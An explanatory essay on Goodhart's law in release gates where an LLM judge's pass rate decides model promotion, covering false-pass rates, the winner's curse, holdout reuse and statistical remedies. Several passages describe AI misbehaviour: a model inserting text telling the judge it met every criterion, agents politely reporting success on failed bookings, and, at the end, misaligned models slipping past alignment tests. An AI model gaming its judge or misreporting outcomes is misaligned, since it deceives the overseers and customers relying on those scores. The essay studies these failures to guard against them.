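# Goodhart's law when one automated judge's pass threshold decides which model versions are promoted

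## What does a judge's gate measure, and how can its score rise without quality rising?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it to guide decisions. It began as a remark about British monetary policy, but it applies to any decision that depends on a score, such as whether to release a new version of an AI system.

A team that runs a customer-support assistant on a large language model will change it often. It may rewrite the instructions (the prompt), retrain the model or swap it for a newer one, and each time it has to decide whether the new version should replace the old. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many teams use an automated judge instead. The judge is a program, usually a language model itself, that marks each output pass or fail, or gives it a score, according to written criteria (the rubric). If enough outputs pass, the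 new version goes live. This procedure measures how often the judge approves outputs, and that rate can rise while the assistant gets no better at helping customers, or gets worse.

### The promotion loop

The version now in use is the incumbent, and the version that might replace it is the candidate. A typical automated release process runs like this:

1. An engineer, or an optimisation program, proposes a candidate.
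2. The candidate answers every case in the suite, a fixed set of test cases such as 200 past customer enquiries.
3. The judge reads each answer against the rubric and passes or fails it.
4. A script divides the number of passes by the number of cases. The result is the pass rate.
5. The gate, a rule that the team set in advance, promotes the candidate if the pass rate is high enough and otherwise rejects it. A promoted candidate becomes the incumbent.
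6. The process returns to the start, often with the judge's comments on the failed cases as raw material for the next proposal.

A single test tells a team something about one candidate. But if the team repeats the cycle of revising and testing fifty times, using the judge's comments each time, it is searching for whatever the judge will pass. Optimisation pressure means how strongly the verdicts steer that search.

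*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for OpenAI's developer site, gives a worked example of the loop. Its agent summarises about 70 sections of regulatory paperwork for a drug. Four graders score each summary: a script that looks for exact chemical names, a script that compares the length with a target of 100 words, a measure of textual similarity to the source, and GPT-4.1 as a judge with a rubric. The loop generates new prompts from the feedback until the combined score exceeds a target, for which the tutorial suggests 0.8. If ten retries fail, the loop stops and engineers get an alert. An agent that reaches the target replaces the baseline and becomes the starting point for the next round.

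That design has two cut-offs that are easy to confuse. The judge's pass mark applies to a single output. GPT-4.1 returns a number between 0 and 1, and a summary passes at 0.85 or above. The gate's threshold applies to the result for the whole suite. The tutorial's rubric describes scores from 0.75 to 0.99 as excellent work with all the main facts present, so a summary at 0.80 counts as excellent but still fails. Lowering the pass mark to 0.75 could raise the pass rate without changing any summary. Lowering the gate's threshold would leave the pass rate unchanged but let weaker candidates through. A target for the average score works differently, because two summaries at 0.97 and 0.65 average 0.81 and clear a target of 0.8 even though only one of them passes.

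Gates also differ in what they compare the result with. An absolute gate uses a fixed threshold, such as 0.75. A comparative gate requires the candidate to do no worse than the incumbent, or to beat it by some margin. MLflow, a widely used tool for managing machine-learning models, supports both by letting users set a minimum value for a metric and a minimum change from a baseline model. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a comparative gate. A new model is "blessed" if, for example, its metrics are no lower than the baseline's, and the next component in the pipeline may then push it to production.

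When a gate compares the candidate with the incumbent, a judge that is too lenient is usually lenient with both, so the shared error largely cancels. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) prefers this comparison to absolute scoring for loosely specified narrative tasks in its release gate for anti-money-laundering software. That gate also includes human adjudication, fixed checks on format and policy, several judges, and monitoring after release. The error doesn't cancel when the candidate differs from the incumbent in exactly the features that mislead the judge, and a search that follows the judge's comments is likely to produce such candidates.

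Comparative gates also allow quality to decline gradually. *OmniPilot* (2026), a system that advises on how to run language models on clusters of graphics processors, promotes a new version of its prediction model if the error has grown by no more than half a percentage point. In the one promotion cycle that the paper reports, the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%. The new version had more data behind it and may well have been the better choice. Still, ten such steps would add three points of error without a single rejection, and a pass rate could fall in the same way. A gate with no tolerance, however, can reject a version that is no worse, because scores vary from run to run. In three runs of *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026), the starting prompt was entered as a candidate to replace itself and failed the gate by one or two items.

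An absolute threshold depends on the judge it was set for. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced a Mistral-Small model that reviewed proposals with the next version and kept the same prompt and threshold. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked set changed. After such a swap, a gate at 0.75 would have kept promoting and rejecting model versions, with no sign that its scores no longer distinguished between most of them.

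A person reading the scores might notice that they had risen without quality rising, but an automated gate can promote a version without anyone reading them. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) distinguishes ordinary evaluation, where someone interprets the judge's output as a measurement, from an automated pipeline, where the output is a decision that the pipeline carries out. The paper concludes that validity is a property of the judge together with the rule that uses its score. The judge may also have much in common with the system under test. In OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, the sample code uses GPT-5.5 by default for both the agent and the judge, so the judge has a fair chance of missing the agent's mistakes.

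### What the pass rate is made of

Suppose every output is either good or bad in the sense the team cares about. For a support assistant, a good output might be one that solves the customer's problem without breaking company policy. True quality, q, is the share of outputs that are good.

A suite and a rubric may not capture that property at all. This is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a score supports the claims people base on it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A company's private suite normally lacks even the peer review that those benchmarks went through.

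Even with a sensible definition of "good", the judge makes two sorts of error. Let s be the true-pass rate, the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and f the false-pass rate, the share of bad outputs that it passes. Good outputs make up a share q of the suite and contribute q·s to the pass rate. Bad outputs make up the remaining 1 − q and contribute (1 − q)·f. There is no other way to pass, so

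pass rate = q·s + (1 − q)·f.

This is the law of total probability. Statisticians have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and the standard reference is Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges.

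For example, a support assistant might be tested on 200 cases with a gate at 0.75. The incumbent gives 120 good answers and 80 bad ones, so q is 0.60. The judge passes 108 of the good answers (90%) and 16 of the bad ones (20%), so the pass rate is 124 out of 200, or 0.62.

The team then edits the prompt, and the new replies warmly restate the customer's problem and end with a confident assurance that everything is settled. The assistant solves no more problems than before, but the judge now passes 55% of the bad answers (44 of them). The pass rate rises to 0.76 (152 of 200), and the gate promotes the candidate. Another round of similar edits lowers accuracy, with q falling to 0.55, but f rises to 0.60 and the pass rate is still about 0.77. The table compares these versions with one that really improved.

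| Version | Good answers (q) | True-pass rate (s) | False-pass rate (f) | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Pass rate | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 120 (0.60) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 108 | 16 | 0.62 | 87% |
| Same quality, more persuasive | 120 (0.60) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 108 | 44 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Lower quality, more persuasive still | 110 (0.55) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 99 | 54 | 0.77 | 65% |
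| Real improvement | 160 (0.80) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 144 | 8 | 0.76 | 95% |

The candidate that solves 40 more problems and the candidate that solves no more both get 152 passes. A gate that uses only the pass rate cannot distinguish them, and it would rank the third version, which got worse, slightly above both. A rise in the pass rate without a matching rise in true quality is a divergence.

Rewriting the formula as f + (s − f)·q shows how the incentives change as the false-pass rate, f, rises. With the incumbent's error rates, each extra percentage point of true quality adds 0.70 points to the pass rate, while each extra point on the false-pass rate adds 0.40. Once f reaches 0.55, a point of quality adds only 0.35, less than the 0.40 still gained from another point on the false-pass rate. As the judge becomes easier to mislead, real improvements therefore raise the score less, and a search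 that follows the score increasingly favors raising the false-pass rate over improving quality.

The true-pass rate can also rise, for example when clearer formatting leads the judge to pass more answers that were already right. This is mostly harmless, and even if the judge passed every good answer from the incumbent, the pass rate would reach only 0.68.

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge's pass rate overstates true quality when quality is low and understates it when quality is high. The pass rate equals true quality at f / (1 − s + f), which is about 0.67 for the incumbent's judge.

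A false-pass rate of 0.20 is realistic. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested a small language model as judge on simulated customer-service conversations, where a check of the final database showed whether the agent had done its job. The judge passed 17.3% of the failures with a generic rubric and 11.5% with a rubric evolved against labelled examples. The difference is only three conversations, so the evidence that the second rubric is better is thin, but both rates are close enough to 0.20 to make that figure plausible. They argue that the false-pass rate matters more than overall agreement with the true outcomes, because a false pass lets a broken agent ship, while a false fail only means another attempt.

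Some judges do much worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a production judge for transaction agents and found that it caught about a fifth of the defect patterns. If it caught the same proportion of individual bad answers, an assumption the paper avoids, f would be about 0.80. With s at 0.90, an assistant that went from 60% to 80% good answers would then gain two percentage points on its pass rate.

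A team that has human labels for a sample of outputs can estimate s and f, then solve the formula for true quality: q = (pass rate − f) / (s − f). Lee and colleagues recommend this correction and warn that without it, reported improvements may reflect the judge's errors. The correction requires error rates that are right for the version under test. Suppose the support team measured f on the incumbent, found 0.20, and applied the correction to the persuasive candidate with its pass rate of 0.76. The team would estimate true quality at 0.80 and report a twenty-point improvement that had not occurred.

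According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction still works when the proportion of good and bad outputs changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is correct. If the judge's error rates differ between the models it grades, using one shared set of labels biases the comparison. A prompt edit that makes bad answers more convincing makes the verdict depend on more than correctness. The values of s and f therefore depend on both the judge and the version it grades, so nobody can measure them once and reuse them across fifty rounds of editing.

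### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same idea, arguably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". One of his examples, from 1976, is close to a promotion gate. Test scores are useful signs of achievement under ordinary teaching, but they lose that value once they become the goal of the teaching. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audit in British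 universities.

These formulations describe a result but not its mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic model, someone wants a goal G, can observe only a proxy M, and accepts every state of the world in which M is at least some threshold c. A judge's gate fits this model, with the pass rate as M and true quality as G.

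Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a positive error. A team that writes twenty prompts of similar quality and promotes the one with the highest pass rate will, on average, promote one that the judge scored too high. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is mild in their simple model, where candidates above the threshold are still better on average than the rest, but by less than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the effect to picking basketball players by height alone and calls it the easiest variant to beat, because one can use Bayesian reasoning to discount a high score in advance.

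The strength of Goodhart's effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough that their distribution has a thicker power-law tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A pass rate lies between 0 and 1 and cannot have such a tail, so the theorem does not apply directly. It does show that selecting the best score and accepting a small discount relies on an assumption about the distribution of errors.

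In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose the support team compared its judge with human graders on the incumbent's replies, most of them about a hundred words long. After many rounds, the candidates write six hundred words under headings and quote the refund policy, and nobody has compared the judge with humans on replies like these. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, the proxy was always a rough approximation, good enough for ordinary cases. In the second, the relationship really changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* rates extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be abrupt.

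Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a judge may come to treat length as a sign of quality, and selection by that judge then yields longer answers that are no better. At the support desk, the feature might be a closing confirmation, since conversations in which the assistant solved the problem often end with one. If the assistant is instructed to end every reply with a confirmation, failed conversations will contain it too, and the judge can no longer use it to tell them from successful ones. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions of this sort, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also applies it to selection without any intervention.

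Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A contractor whose fee depends on promotions may study the rubric and write prompts that satisfy its wording. A model that has learned from the judge's verdicts may add a line to its answer telling the judge that it has met every criterion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) argues that this variant was unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

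The variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, but different parts of the promotion loop cause them. A pass threshold alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, even if the candidates were written without reference to the judge. Causal effects arise when an engineer or an optimiser reads the verdicts and changes the features that seem to earn passes. Adversarial effects require that whoever or whatever produces the candidates gains something from the judge's approval.

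### The routes to a higher score

When a pass rate rises from 0.62 to 0.76, one or more of several things may have happened. In the formula, q or f may have risen. The suite's q may have diverged from the q that customers experience. Or the number the script printed may not be a fair estimate of the pass rate.

- Real improvement. The assistant solves more problems and the judge notices. Ramanath (2026) reports a case at the digital bank Nubank, where a team developed customer-support agents with a language-model judge and automatic prompt optimisation. More customers resolved their problems through self-service than with earlier versions of the agents, and scores from offline simulation correlated strongly with results in live use. Nothing in Goodhart's law rules this out, and a team that sees its pass rate rise should count it among the live explanations.

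- A higher false-pass rate. The candidate's bad answers become more convincing. Quinn and colleagues describe the typical form in agents that act on a customer's behalf: the agent verifies the customer's identity, explains its plan and signs off politely, while the booking has in fact failed with an error. A judge that reads the transcript for tone and completeness will pass it.

- Fitting the suite's own cases. Here the judge may be flawless. The candidate does better on the 200 enquiries in the suite and no better on the thousands that arrive each day. The crudest form is a prompt that contains the answers, and there are subtler ones. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), early versions of a prompt for classifying quotations named the default category and gave the approximate frequency of the others, in line with what the researchers expected to find. Taking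 those hints out lowered the combined score by about 0.04. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a robotics benchmark on which coding agents gained on the evaluations that they could query and lost on hidden variations of the same tasks. Fitting does not require any leak of test items, either. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model a developer who knows which tasks an evaluator will use, and they prove that no fixed, published selection can guarantee the best result across all the tasks that matter when the evaluator is aware of only some of them. A suite that stays the same for a year is a fixed selection in this sense.

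- Faults in the scoring code or the labels, as in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), where 87% of the hits for a rule that searched Chinese transcripts for the word "human" turned out to be the word for "artificial intelligence", which begins with the same two characters.

- Chance, which favours whichever candidate happened to draw a good run: in *Build, Don't Play* (2026), a project to develop a game-playing program, the best of many saved versions was 1.2 to 2.1 points ahead on the random seeds that the team had used to choose it, and 0.7 points behind on fresh ones.

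## How much can chance and repeated attempts achieve on their own?

A version can clear a threshold by luck, even when nobody has tuned it to the judge and the judge makes no mistakes. A suite is a sample of the enquiries that customers might send, so a different 200 enquiries would have produced a different pass rate. A version's long-run pass rate is the share of its outputs that the judge would pass over an unlimited supply of fresh cases. The gate uses the pass rate from one sample as an estimate of that figure.

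### Several attempts at one threshold

Suppose the support team's gate is set at 0.80, or 160 passes out of 200 cases, and a candidate's long-run pass rate is 0.78. If the cases are independent, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 156 and a standard deviation of 5.9. The candidate should fail, but it gets 160 or more passes with probability 0.28. If the team submits five such candidates, each on its own fresh sample, at least one passes the gate with probability 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 0.80. With ten candidates, the probability is 0.96. A version with a long-run pass rate of 0.82, which should pass, fails about one time in five.

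Most teams reuse the same 200 cases, which changes the calculation. If the version and the judge are both deterministic, resubmitting an unchanged version gives the same score, so five attempts are no more likely to produce a pass than one. Five different rewrites have a better chance than a single attempt but a worse one than five independent attempts, because they get many of the same cases right and wrong. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one passes is about 0.61. If the 200 cases happen to be easy, they inflate every rewrite's score, and further attempts on the same cases will not reveal it.

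These figures assume that nobody learns from a failed attempt. A team that reads the failed cases and patches them one by one can have a much better chance of passing than five independent draws would give it, even if the model gets no better at handling enquiries outside the suite.

### The winner's curse

Picking the best of several scores adds a bias, the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Statisticians also call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value the most.

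On 200 cases, the measured pass rate of a version with a true pass rate of 0.78 has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. The best of four independent scores is on average 1.03 standard errors above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it. If all the candidates have a true pass rate of 0.78, the top score will average about 0.81 with four candidates and about 0.83 with 16. The gap between the winner's score and its true pass rate shrinks when the candidates' true pass rates are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their figures, so it is largest for a team choosing between near-identical rewrites.

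Many loops apply the rule "keep the candidate if it scores no lower than the incumbent" and store the winning score as the one the next candidate must match, so the recorded score can never fall. If 50 candidates of equal quality are scored independently, the record rises from 0.78 to about 0.85, with four or five promotions along the way. The final incumbent would still score about 0.78 if rerun on new cases, even though a chart of the record looks like steady progress.

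Rescoring the incumbent beside each candidate, on fresh cases every time, stops the record from drifting but doesn't prevent bad promotions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, prove that if every proposal is slightly harmful, a keep-if-better rule still accepts some of them, so true performance declines even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. Suppose each candidate is one point worse than the incumbent and the measured difference on 200 cases has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is within the range they observed. The gate then accepts about a third of the candidates. After 50 rounds the assistant has lost about 16 points, although the promotions showed an average measured gain of 1.5 points each.

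The same bias affects public leaderboards, where many developers supply the candidates. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it by repeatedly drawing smaller random sets of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each set, and measuring how far the winner's score on the small set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to the size of the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment lowered the top score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the adjusted score was 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point adjustment. Keeping the tasks private does not remove the bias, because it comes from sampling noise, not leaked tasks.

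Xu and colleagues also give a rule for how many cases are needed to keep the winner's expected inflation below a chosen limit. The number of cases grows with the inverse square of the limit. For the best of four equal and independent candidates at 0.78, holding the inflation to one point takes about 1,800 cases.

### How much to discount a high score

If quality and error both follow normal distributions and are independent, there is a simple correction for a score read off a noisy test:

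expected quality = m + r × (score − m), where r = v² / (v² + e²).

Here m is the average quality of the team's candidates, v is the standard deviation of their quality, and e is the standard deviation of the error. The fraction r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. The correction pulls every score towards the average, so statisticians call it shrinkage.

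This example uses the long-run pass rate as the measure of quality for now. Suppose m is 0.78 and a candidate scores 0.82 on 200 cases. If the team's candidates usually differ by about two points (v = 2, e = 2.9), r is 0.32 and the candidate's expected long-run pass rate is 0.793, below the gate's threshold. If they usually differ by five points, r is 0.74 and the expected rate is 0.81. The same score can therefore justify different decisions, depending on how much the team's candidates usually vary.

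Adding cases reduces only part of the error. In the first example, using 2,000 cases lowers e to 0.9 and raises r to 0.82. But if the team cares about true quality, and the judge's leniency varies between versions with a standard deviation of four points, that variation is also part of e, and adding cases doesn't reduce it. Even with infinitely many cases, r would be only 0.20.

The formula also shows that promoting every candidate with a measured gain is usually the wrong rule. When the noise is independent between candidates, Hu and Tang's version says to accept a change only if the measured gain exceeds −μ × e²/v², where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, v is the spread of those effects, and e is the standard error of the measured gain. If the average proposal makes things two points worse, with a spread of two points and a standard error of 2.2, a candidate has to win by about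 2.5 points before promotion is worthwhile on average. A threshold of zero is right only when the average proposal has no effect. To set the threshold, a team has to know μ and v, which it can learn only by scoring many past candidates on cases that weren't used to choose them.

### When a higher threshold stops helping

Shrinkage offers some comfort, because each extra point of score still buys a fixed fraction of a point of quality, however high the score. As the earlier result on power-law tails showed, that comfort depends on the normal curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens with other distributions. In one of their models a score is the sum of quality V and an independent error X, and a selector accepts anything that scores at least t. They prove that

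E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

so that with an extreme enough threshold, the accepted options are on average no better than a random pick. The theorem has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. When the sum of two independent draws of X is very large, this is nearly always because one of them is huge, and not because both are fairly large.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

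An option can reach a very high score through exceptional quality or exceptional error. Under these conditions, exceptional error is so much more common that nearly every option above the threshold has only ordinary quality. Under a companion theorem for errors with very thin tails, such as normally distributed errors, expected quality rises without limit as t grows, provided that quality has no upper limit.

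The first theorem cannot apply directly to a pass rate either, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1 and the threshold t therefore cannot grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards among the ways to prevent the failure, but they add that a bounded error can still be heavy-tailed in practice if it takes large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over its range.

A pass rate can behave in much the same way if a few versions win passes wholesale. Suppose one candidate in ten is a better version, with a long-run pass rate of 0.84, and the rest are at 0.78. Suppose also that one candidate in a thousand, good or ordinary, happens to contain a phrase that makes the judge pass every answer. The binomial distribution then gives these results for a single attempt on 200 cases:

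| Threshold | Share of promoted candidates that are better versions |
|---|---|
| No gate | 10% |
| 0.80 | 27% |
| 0.85 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

Raising the threshold works very well up to a point, after which the benefit disappears. At 0.95, nearly every promoted candidate contains the phrase, and candidates that contain it are no more likely than chance to be better versions. So the theorem's conclusion can hold for a bounded score even though its proof doesn't cover that case. A team whose candidates usually score about 0.80 therefore has reason to look closely at one that scores 0.97.

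The reassuring theorem about thin tails assumes that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is normal and averages zero at every level of quality, but occurs only among middling options. Extreme scores then come from middling options with large positive errors, and expected quality again returns to the average. A judge could plausibly produce this pattern if it graded clear successes and clear failures correctly but made errors on the cases in between. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models (models that learn to score answers from human preferences) and found scores that looked thin-tailed. They suspect that such models fail under heavy optimisation because their error depends on quality. The later discussion of training against one judge returns to this failure.

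### What repeated use does to a suite

So far, we have assumed that the candidates could all have been created before anyone ran the suite. In a real loop, the results of the first forty-nine candidates shape the fiftieth, and the usual statistics don't account for this dependence.

For k versions that the team fixes in advance, the probability that any score differs from its long-run value by more than ε on n cases is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 50 versions and 200 cases, every score is within 14 points of that value with 95% confidence. Getting within two points would take about 9,500 cases. The bound no longer applies once the choice of the next version depends on earlier scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that this problem remains even when the test set is hidden and no test example leaks into training, because the scores carry information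 about the test set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy, even when the data contain no pattern. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, all with random features and coin-flip labels. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label agreed in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out examples. The classifier scored over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

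*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contest leaderboards that uses only the scores. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote's advantage on the hidden labels grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels, but on any other data the vote is no better than chance. A promotion loop that returns the judge's comments on each failed case reveals far more per attempt than a single score does.

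### Remedies and what they guarantee

The simplest remedy is to require a pass rate higher than the threshold itself. If only versions above 0.80 should be promoted, the gate can require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to be above 0.80, which on 200 cases means 170 passes, or 0.85. A candidate with a true pass rate of 0.78 then has less than a 1% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 4% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The drawback is that a version at 0.82, which deserves promotion, passes only about one time in six. Much of this drawback comes from the small suite, since on 2,000 cases the required pass rate falls to about 0.815.

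Limiting attempts can cap the probability that an unworthy candidate passes, even when the developer uses earlier answers to choose candidates. In SparseValidate, a scheme from Dwork and colleagues, a developer asks yes-or-no questions about the held-out set, such as whether a candidate reaches the threshold. The scheme stops answering after m questions or B yes answers. If an unworthy candidate would pass a fresh suite with probability β, one chosen using earlier answers passes with probability at most mᴮ × β. A developer who has heard only "no" has learnt very little about the cases, so those answers could have led to only a few different candidates. With 50 attempts and one promotion, a gate at 174 passes (0.87) keeps that probability below 5% for a candidate with a true pass rate of 0.78. Allowing three promotions from the same suite raises the required gate to 183 passes. The guarantee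 covers only yes-or-no answers, so it no longer holds once someone reads which cases failed.

The reusable holdout, or Thresholdout, is a more permissive scheme from the same paper. It compares a candidate's average on a development set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, the developer gets only the development figure. If they differ by more than a margin, the developer gets the held-out figure with random noise added, and the scheme deducts one unit from a budget. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the theorem's constants are so large that, taken literally, it requires about five million cases to answer 50 questions to within five points, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the values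 in the proof are not meant for direct application. In the coin-flip experiment they used much looser settings on 10,000 cases, which prevented the overfitting.

Blum and Hardt's scheme, the Ladder, works much like a promotion gate. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise it repeats the old score. Its error grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test cases, so thousands of attempts produce little more error than dozens. The formal guarantee is also out of reach for a small suite, because their theorem requires more than 30,000 cases to keep the error within ten points over 50 submissions. The practical version replaces the fixed margin with a paired comparison, counting a candidate as an improvement only if its case-by-case advantage exceeds one standard error. A team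 could adopt that rule in an afternoon, but it should apply one ladder to the whole team, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases the scheme needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts that submit.

### How bad is it in practice?

In machine learning practice, overfitting from repeated testing has been much milder than the worst case that the theory describes. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had been reusing for years. Accuracy dropped, by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old set went with more than a point on the new one. If the gains had come from overfitting to the old test set, the later models should have lost their lead on the new one. Recht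 and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and final rankings of contests on the Kaggle platform, where entrants submit repeatedly against the public part of the test data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether the latest model is clearly better than the last one is unknowingly running the Ladder. Another, from Arora and Zhang (2021) in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, is that machine-learning test sets typically hold at least ten thousand examples. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so it is about seven times as large on a suite of 200 as on one of ten thousand. According to one of the NeurIPS (2019) reviews of the Kaggle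 study, the researchers named small test sets as a possible reason for the overfitting they did see.

Newer tests have mostly found modest harm, with exceptions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed published searches for the best training settings. Among the searches that had found some real improvement, about 60% showed no loss from trusting the validation score. In about 10%, the final choice was worse on new data than the first setting tried. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) deliberately tuned 36,000 models, including small language models, on the test data. This inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a large image set and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small language tasks. The rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage.

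Two details of that study are less reassuring for a promotion gate. When only one model in a comparison had been tuned on the test set, 18 of 40 models changed rank. The same imbalance arises when a gate compares a candidate that has been tuned over many rounds on the suite with an incumbent that has not. The study also used random search, in which no trial draws on earlier results, and Fregonara and colleagues warn that methods that use those results could overfit more.

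Hu and Tang's experiments come closest to a promotion loop. Language models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions, four rewrites per round, and a rewrite replaced the current instruction only if it scored better on a small set of cases that was reused every round. The tasks (sorting questions, sorting bank enquiries and school mathematics) have known answers, so scoring didn't need a judge that could be misled, and a further 600 cases measured real accuracy. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of new proposals improved on the current one. The final instruction's score on the reused set overstated its real accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 cases, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A suite of 200 is near the better end of that range, but an overstatement of a few points is still as large as the margin that decides many promotions.

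When cases are reused, the incumbent's lucky score also makes promotion harder for every later candidate, so the loop may settle early on a version that was promoted partly by luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their data are consistent with it but don't prove it. Drawing fresh cases every round should remove this added difficulty, but in the one setting where they tried it, the final result was no better.

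Hu and Tang tested two more cautious gates, one based on the shrinkage formula and one that chose a winner on half the cases and confirmed it on the other half. Neither reliably beat plain keep-if-better over whole runs. Significance tests lose their guarantee in such a loop because the loop picks the best of several candidates before testing and then reuses the same cases. The evidence therefore supports the statistical remedies more as protection against false reports of progress than as a way to get a better assistant. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 cases that had never influenced a promotion removed the average bias in reported progress, though a single estimate could still be off by about six points.

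## Is rejecting failed versions safer than training against the judge?

A team can use a judge's verdicts to discard the versions that fail, or it can train on the verdicts so that the next version is more likely to pass. Both procedures select for passing, but Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 post that they differ in kind, not only in degree. The post is about tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, though the reasoning applies to any property that a test detects imperfectly.

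### The case for discarding

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post about using such tests in training, restates MacDermott's example. It has three premises:

- The developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and only 10% of the ideas work.
- The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, provided that the models come from ideas on that list.
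- The test is easy to circumvent. For any misaligned model that fails, a small change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would produce a misaligned model that passes.

One option is to penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. By the third premise, training can remove the penalty with a small change that leaves the model misaligned. A model that would have failed now passes, and the chance that the finished model is aligned stays at about 10%. MacDermott presents this result as likely, not proven, because nobody can say exactly how a penalty will alter training.

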